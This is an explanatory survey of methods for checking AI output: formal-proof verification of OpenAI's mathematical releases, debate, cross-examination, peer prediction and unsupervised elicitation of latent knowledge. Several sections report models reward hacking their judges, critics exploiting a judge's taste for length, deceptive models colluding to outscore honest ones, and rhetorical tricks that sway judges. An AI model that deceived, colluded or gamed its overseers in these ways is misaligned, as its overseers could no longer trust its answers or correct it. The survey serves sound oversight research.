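Software can compare statements too. *FaithSieve* (2026) breaks a proof into smaller claims, translates each into Lean and scores how well the translation preserves the original assumptions and conclusion. An automatic checker rates the match for each assumption from 0 to 1, and these ratings are averaged to score the assumptions. A translation that preserves three of four assumptions and replaces the fourth with something unrelated gets 0.75 for its assumptions, even though that replacement may make the whole proof irrelevant. The checker's ratings are judgments about meaning, so they can be wrong in the same way as a model judge's verdicts.

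### OpenAI's 372 results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems, all from an unreleased internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Reviewing the proofs would therefore take much longer than producing them did.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the collection four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced some kind of result for about 9% of them.

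About 156 of the results (42%) came with complete Lean proofs, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. The figures may differ because the sources counted differently or because OpenAI added proofs after the release, as it had said it would. For these results, the main remaining question is whether each formal statement matches the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements match.

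Some matches take more work to confirm than others. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch. A statement that needs dozens of new definitions would take much longer to check, because an error in any of them could change its meaning.

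The other 58% of results had no complete Lean proof, so people have to check the arguments. OpenAI warns in its notes on the collection that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 proofs. These counts include only the errors found by then, and few people could have read many of the 722 manuscripts in four days. Leech and colleagues add that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

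A single sign error led to all three withdrawals. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Other results in the collection also depend on each other. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. A reader who checks only that manuscript and finds no mistake still can't be sure of its conclusion.

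A Lean proof also does not guarantee that the manuscript is correct. For an earlier release of ten proofs in August 2026, OpenAI's model wrote the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised the results. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) therefore treats the link between the published mathematics and the Lean version as essential to the assessment. The manuscript could contain an error that the formal proof avoids, or state a stronger theorem than the one Lean checked.

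Formalising the remaining results may expose more mistakes without overturning many theorems. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

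## Debate, cross-examination and peer prediction

A judge that knows less than the model it is judging can miss an error even when it searches carefully. In debate, an opponent is rewarded for showing the judge the error. In cross-examination, a second model questions the first. Peer prediction scores each answer by how well it predicts other models' answers.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system gains by pointing out the other's mistakes.

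"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can settle the debate by deciding only whether the passport would arrive in time.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers shows why this might be true. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half, and so on.

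| Range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Exposing a false count of the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still check only one number. In theory, debate lets a judge limited to quick calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This result assumes perfect debaters and a judge that makes no mistakes in those calculations.

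Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs chose which pixels to reveal to a classifier that could see only six, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could not lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Flaws that are too costly to find

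Bob wins the argument about primes because he can tell which half is wrong. In other arguments, he may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob runs a quick test and learns that the number isn't prime, so at least one of her 1,000 statements is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. Bob could show the judge the test instead, but many arguments have no such shortcut. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so she can produce her argument with little effort. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*.

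*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to name the false one. The prover must then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

A bet shows why this helps. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. An honest estimator gives every step a probability of 99%. If the prover insists that a particular step is certain, it is betting against that estimate, and at fair odds it wins 1 if the step is true and loses 99 if it is false. A prover that picks a step blindly therefore gains 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0 on average. It can't profit from a flaw that it can't locate, and the judge still knows from the estimates to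 expect one false step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent needs. Their result requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A true claim may lack a stable argument if its only known proof is a long chain in which every step must hold.

### Debates about hidden texts

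Early experiments with language models gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments and quotations. A program marked a quotation as verified if it appeared in the story.

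The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Help given to the judge | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

In a debate between a right answer and a wrong one, a judge who rejects the right answer must accept the wrong one. Human judges with 88% accuracy therefore accepted the wrong answer 12% of the time, and their choice multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 7.3. The model judge's choice multiplies those odds by 3.2. When human judges discarded verdicts they were less than 75% confident in, they kept 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right.

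When arguments were selected for persuasiveness, judges were more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser, who has no opponent to expose a false argument. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was right.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Debate again beat a single adviser. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. It helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate.

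Kenton and colleagues also examined cases in which the adviser chose which answer to argue for, as an ordinary assistant does. Judges were equally convinced by right and wrong answers, so their approval was no evidence that an answer was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also slightly more of the right ones.

### When one critique is enough

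*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports later experiments that show when a critic helps a judge that can already see the whole problem. One model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. Another copy of that model acts as the critic and decides whether to agree, and a weaker model then judges the solution. The experiments compare this setup with one that has a defence but no critic.

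The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The F1 score for right answers combines the share of the judge's "right" verdicts that are correct with the share of right answers the judge marks as right. The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way. The last column of the table shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

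| Critic and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
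| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance, and a simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was no better, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but users can test whether a critic is better than the judge at this task before they rely on it.

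Where the critic helped, the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the false rejection rate barely changed. If a judge accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones (assumed figures), its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is right by 3.0. Lowering the 30% to 21% would raise that multiplier to 4.3.

In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate, so the rebuttals added almost nothing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which the best alternative to debate was "double consultancy", where two advisers argue separately. Someone using a chat window can therefore skip the debate and ask a strong second model for one critique.

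Some judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreements together. With the weakest judge, the cooperative format did better than debate by 6.3% on average, but with two stronger judges it did worse, by 3.7% and 2.8%.

### People as judges

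*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments, about which roughly half the participants started with a false belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

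The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. A verdict with the group's final accuracy multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.4, compared with 7.3 in Khan and colleagues' study, where debaters could prove their points with quotations. Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards made almost no difference.

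Results were less consistent for model judges. When the judges were not assigned a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% without debate to 90.4% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Rhetoric can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about which suspect committed a crime. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to fix the reader's first impression. Across all four tactics, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was right, but no single tactic had a statistically significant effect.

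If a judge would otherwise choose the right suspect 60% of the time, a shift of that size towards the liar would lower that to about 51%, little better than a coin toss. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary arguments may have a smaller effect. But training a model to win debates would reward it for finding tactics that work.

### Training models to debate

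Most of these experiments used existing models as debaters, whereas the original proposal was to train models to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model based on Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of judgements in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

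Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic also kept accuracy near its peak for much longer, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

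The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, even when the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

### Cross-examination

Cross-examination uses one model to question another about the facts surrounding a claim and look for contradictions in the replies. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), the examiner is given a claim and generates several questions, then follow-ups until it has no more or reaches a limit. It then labels the claim correct or incorrect. The same model can fill both roles in separate conversations.

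In one exchange, ChatGPT claimed that the Irish songwriter Ben Findon wrote "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". The examiner, also ChatGPT, asked who the listed songwriters were and what nationality Findon was. ChatGPT named Findon, Mike Myers and Robert Puzey, and said Findon was British. The examiner then asked for more sources that credited Findon as a co-writer. ChatGPT gave five, and its description of the album's notes again listed all three writers. The examiner rejected the claim because Findon was only one of three writers, but didn't mention the contradiction about his nationality.

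Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four factual tests. The table shows results for ChatGPT examining its own claims, using the majority verdict of three examinations. The last column gives the odds multiplier when ChatGPT simply answered "yes" when asked whether it was sure. Both multipliers are calculated from the published acceptance and rejection figures.

| Test | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Odds multiplier | Multiplier for "Are you sure?" |
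|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 97.2% | 24.2% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 95.6% | 19.2% | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Natural Questions | 88.4% | 23.9% | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| PopQA | 85.0% | 16.0% | 5.3 | 1.4 |

Cross-examination was much more informative than asking the model whether it was sure, but each examination took about seven questions. The results come from 2023 models and questions about simple facts. They also don't prove that the examiner based its verdicts on the contradictions, since it may have recognised some false claims without the replies.

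The method fails when the model's wrong answers support each other. The researchers read a sample of the examinations in which the examiner accepted a false claim, and in about 80% of them the model had answered questions wrongly. For example, ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, although it has six. Under questioning, it correctly said that the shape has eight faces and 12 edges but repeated that it has eight corners, and the examiner accepted the claim.

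A better examiner could have caught this error, because for any solid of this kind, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. ChatGPT's figures give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, so at least one of them had to be wrong. A person can check answers the same way by asking the model for quantities that a formula connects, then doing the calculation without the model.

### Scoring answers by what they predict

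Unlike debate and cross-examination, which need a judge who can follow the exchange, peer prediction doesn't require anyone to decide whether an answer is right. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) for opinions that nobody can check, such as product reviews. Each reviewer's reward depends on how well their review predicts another reviewer's.

Suppose two mechanics, Ana and Ben, separately inspect a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each inspection gives the right result 80% of the time. Before Ana reports, the chance that Ben will say "good" is 50%. If Ana says "good", it rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Ana's score is

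ln(probability of Ben's report given Ana's / probability of Ben's report beforehand)

If both say "good", she scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31. If she says "good" and Ben says "bad", she scores ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45. The table gives her average score under different strategies when whoever calculates the probabilities assumes both mechanics are honest.

| Ana's strategy | Ben's strategy | How often they agree | Ana's average score |
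|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 68% | 0.07 |
| Reports the opposite | Honest | 32% | −0.21 |
| Always says "good" | Honest | 50% | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite | Reports the opposite | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always says "good" | Always says "good" | 100% | 0.31 |

Ana's best strategy is to be honest as long as Ben is. But if both reverse their findings, they score as well as they would by being honest, and if both always say "good", they score higher. If the scorer learned that both always say "good", the scorer would give that report a probability of 1, and their score would fall to ln(1/1) = 0.

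### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this idea to language models. Several participants answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. An answer scores well if seeing it makes the other answers easier to predict.

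The first of two theorems assumes that all the models share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by changing only its own strategy, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected reward. The predictor also earns a score for accurate predictions, which gives it a reason to report its probabilities honestly.

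The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as every model's beliefs come from the same population and the differences have a limit. Honesty is then nearly the best strategy if the number of participants and the number of predictors are both at least

(16K/ε) × ln(K/ε + A/δ)

K combines a limit on how much one answer can affect the probability of another with a limit on how far the models' beliefs can differ. ε is the most that a model could gain by lying, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and A is the number of possible answers. With K = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and A = 4, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many predictors. The main experiments used a handful of participants and often one predictor, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results.

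In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a predictor with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the accuracy that the deceptive training had removed. Using a model judge's ratings as the reward recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could separate honest participants from copies of the same model told to deceive. Peer prediction generally worked better as the participants became larger relative to the predictor, and it still worked when they were over 100 times its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak predictor can't solve the problem itself and relies more on the answer it sees, so whether that answer is helpful or misleading makes a bigger difference to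 its predictions. Model judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

The trend is uneven. With Qwen2.5-7B participants, a predictor with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy higher on 78.5% of questions. That share was only 44.3% with Qwen2.5-3B as the predictor, but 74.1% with the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of half a billion parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model that judged answers directly reached 0.24, so someone with a reasonably capable judge would have learned more about correctness by asking it. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

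### Errors that participants share

Peer prediction compares answers only with other answers, so a common mistake can score well. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones. A 360-million-parameter predictor was less vulnerable to this, though its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

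Honest models can cause the same problem because they often make the same mistakes. Suppose three participants share a misconception and the fourth has the right answer. The predictor initially assigns each other participant a 50% chance of holding the misconception. That chance rises to 70% given a mistaken answer and falls to 30% given the right one. Summed over the other three participants, each mistaken answer scores 2 × ln(0.7/0.5) + ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.16. The right answer scores 3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = −1.53 and comes last.

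Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can help predict worse ones, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. In this example, a predictor that recognised the trap would expect the misconception even after seeing the right answer, so the penalty would shrink. To do this, the predictor must have some understanding of the problem.

Prelec's method, from *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), asks the participants themselves to predict what others will say, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Suppose 70% of a large group hold a misconception and expect only 5% to give the right answer. The other 30% know the right answer but are also aware of the misconception, so they expect 25% to get it right. The geometric mean of everyone's predictions for the right answer is 8%. The right answer scores ln(0.30/0.08)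 = 1.3, while the misconception scores −0.2 because it is less common than the group predicted. A correct minority can therefore outscore the majority if its members know they are a minority. If all the participants hold the misconception, nobody gives the right answer, so no score can identify it.

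## Recovering what the model knows without labelled answers

Voting, debate and peer prediction all start from models' answers, but a model may have information that its answers leave out or contradict. It might repeat a misconception because people often write it, or give the answer that raters would approve of, even though its internal activity distinguishes the true answer from the false one. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

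Training on human labels may not teach a model to report what it knows. Suppose an auditor marks a model's answers about a company's accounts. One model reports what it has worked out from the accounts, and another predicts what the auditor will conclude. Both get full marks when the auditor is right, but the second scores higher when the auditor is wrong.

Unsupervised elicitation tries to avoid this by using no labelled examples of right and wrong. Researchers choose a pattern that true answers should fit, such as not contradicting one another, and search the model for something that fits it. These methods can't recover an answer the model doesn't have, so they offer little help with open problems beyond the model's ability.

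### Contrast-consistent search

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which reads yes-or-no answers from the activations in four steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
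2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the clearest difference between the two versions would be their last word.
4. Train a probe to convert the activations into a probability that the text is true, without telling it any of the answers.

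Call the probe's probability for the "Yes" version p₊ and for the "No" version p₋. Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the questions:

consistency penalty = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))²

confidence penalty = (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would also have zero consistency penalty, so the confidence penalty pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The table shows both penalties for a single question.

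| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe answers "Yes" if the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋ is above 0.5. The first two rows give opposite answers but have the same total penalty, so we can't tell from the penalties whether a probe tracks truth or falsehood. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate when they scored the probe, which requires some known answers. They also describe a way to choose between the readings, in principle, without known answers.

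CCS was tested on ten sets of two-option questions, including questions about film reviews and story endings, with each option correct half the time. The table gives averages for five models. The last column assumes that errors are equally common on both options.

| Method | Accuracy | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% | 1.7 |
| Own answers, adjusted to choose each option half the time | 67.2% | 2.0 |
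| CCS | 71.2% | 2.5 |
| Probe trained on the right answers | 83.7% | 5.1 |

CCS was more accurate than the models' own answers, but the probe trained with labels did much better than CCS, so the activations held a good deal of information that CCS missed.

In a test closer to the original goal, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to encourage more wrong answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompt had little effect on the accuracy of most other models, so this evidence that CCS can identify correct answers when a model gives wrong ones comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

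### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled claims and searches for "true" and "false" labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. It scores a set of labels as

α × (sum of ln P(label | all the other claims and their labels)) − contradictions

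Here P is the probability the model gives to a claim's label after reading the other labelled claims, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. For example, it is a contradiction to label two solutions to the same problem "true" when they end in different numbers.

Suppose there are three claims. With one set of labels, the model gives each label a probability of 90%, and the natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −0.32. Reversing one label might lower its probability to 10% and the other two to 70%, because the pattern is less clear. The sum falls to −3.02, so the first labels score higher in the search. Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, but contradictions between the claims would lower the score.

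The search begins with about eight randomly labelled claims. It then picks a claim, gives it the label the model considers most likely, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape early mistakes, but does so less often as the search continues. The separate repair step matters because Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, so a contradictory pair, which the formula counts twice, lowers the score only as much as a fall of 0.04 in the sum of the logarithms.

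On school mathematics (GSM8K) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), models trained on ICM's labels did as well as models trained on the right answers. On preferences between two chatbot replies, they did better than models trained on crowdsourced labels, which recorded one person's judgment of each pair. The fourth test was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM got 80% right, the same as training on the right answers, while people got 60%.

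Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, the part of RLHF that predicts which replies people prefer. It scored 75.0% on a standard test, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. An assistant trained with the ICM reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-label model, as scored by another of Anthropic's reward models. This win rate measures preference, though, and a preferred reply can still be incorrect.

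As a control, Wen and colleagues made labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random mistakes, and these gave worse results. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, ICM's mistakes are probably ones the model would make anyway, so checking ICM's labels against the same model would not expose them.

ICM also did no better than chance on a task designed to defeat it. The task was to pick the "better" of two poems, which was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference no model could guess.

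### Simpler bootstrapping

Much simpler methods recover most of the same improvement. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests bootstrapping, in which a model labels some claims and then uses those labels as examples when labelling more. In one version, the model starts without examples, uses eight of its own labels as examples in the next round, and uses 128 in the final round. An optional step removes contradictions after each round.

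They measured how much of the gap each method closed between a model with no examples and one with correctly labelled examples. If those two models scored 60% and 80%, a method that scored 75% would close three-quarters of the gap.

| Labels | Gap closed by showing examples | Gap closed by further training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapped, contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

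Random labels contain no information about which claims are true. They help because the examples show the model what the task is and how to reply. Much of the improvement on these tests may therefore come from the model understanding the question better rather than from recovering knowledge.

Details of the original tests also affected the results. The ICM prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to write a number instead of a word. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a model given no examples scored about 75% on the blog task, not the 65% reported earlier, and that correct examples raised this only to about 78%. They think the prompt may be part of the reason. In the TruthfulQA test, the rule against contradictions used the answer key. For a question about Europe's biggest non-capital city, the key marks London, Rome, Moscow and St Petersburg as wrong, so the rule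 forced all four to have the same label. If one was obviously wrong, that could reveal that the others were wrong too.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. When ICM labelled chatbot preferences, its accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. Someone without the right answers would not have known when to stop.

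The simple unsupervised methods also mostly failed to improve with larger training sets. When the number of examples rose from about 2,000 to 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, but some of the unsupervised methods fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy. Training a model on its own labels mostly brings out what it has already learned, whereas correct labels can teach it something new.

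### Training on easy questions

Easy-to-hard generalisation uses labels, but only for questions that people can answer. Developers train a model or probe on these questions and hope that it also works on harder ones. The labels let them tell which end of the probe's scale means "true", which they can't tell from CCS alone. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the easy questions are about whether one number is larger than another.

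On easy questions, the truth and what people believe are usually the same, so a probe could learn to recognise either and score equally well until it reaches a question that people get wrong. Transfer between subjects is also uncertain. When Kadavath and colleagues trained a model on trivia to predict whether it would answer correctly, the AUROC of its predictions was much lower on school mathematics.

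### The most prominent feature

CCS assumes that few things in a model other than truth would behave consistently when a statement is reversed. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this wrong. A probe can instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If h is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, the probe can set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The two probabilities then add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so both penalties are zero and the probe gets a perfect score while ignoring truth.

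The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe. A linear probe may be unable to represent a particular property, and which property it learns depends on what stands out in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

In the first experiment, researchers randomly added "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods at identifying positive reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes had learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, so their outputs didn't indicate whether a review was positive.

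In a more realistic experiment, each prompt included a random opinion of the review from Alice, a character described as an expert. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive or negative. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general views without stating her answer to each question. On the questions those views affected, almost half of the CCS probes learned her answers.

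Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS makes similar predictions to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and has no consistency rule. The consistency rule in CCS therefore seems to add little, and CCS seems to succeed when truth happens to be the most prominent difference between the paired statements.

Wen and colleagues introduced mutual predictability partly to answer this objection. But labels that follow an expert's opinion can also be easy to predict from one another, so mutual predictability doesn't guarantee that the search will find the correct labels.

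### Planted opinions and political statements

Canavan and colleagues tested these methods under conditions that seem likely in real use. They used the 2024 models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B without post-training. They tested CCS, PCA, easy-to-hard probes and bootstrapping, but not ICM itself.

In the first mathematics test, a method had to pick the correct one of two GSM8K solutions. The researchers added a line saying that a professor had given a particular answer, chosen at random from the two solutions. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, accuracy changed by less than 5 points when the researchers added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed the tense. An authority's opinion is apparently much more prominent to a model than style. If a method's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, its verdict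 would multiply the odds that the solution it picked is correct by 2.3 instead of 4.

The political test used statements from a fact-checking website, labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which were unrelated. Every method correctly followed political leaning when the prompt was about which statements were left-wing. But when the prompt was about which were factually correct, every method except combinations of PCA probes still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. The easy-to-hard probe failed in the same way, even though its training labels had nothing to do with politics.

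News comments gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels. Asking about the right property is therefore not enough to make an unsupervised method find it.

### Unbalanced training sets

CCS works best when about half of the claims in its training set are true, but someone without labels can't arrange this. Suppose every claim is false. Then every version ending in "True" is wrong and every version ending in "False" is right, so subtracting the average for each ending should remove the difference between right and wrong along with the difference in wording.

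The results were less clear than this argument predicts. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but significantly worse when all were right.

A more realistic test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It was trained only on comparisons between numbers, not on the unlabelled set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. In their online summary, Canavan and colleagues add that the unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced sets, partly because they picked up features such as length.

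### Questions with no determinate answer

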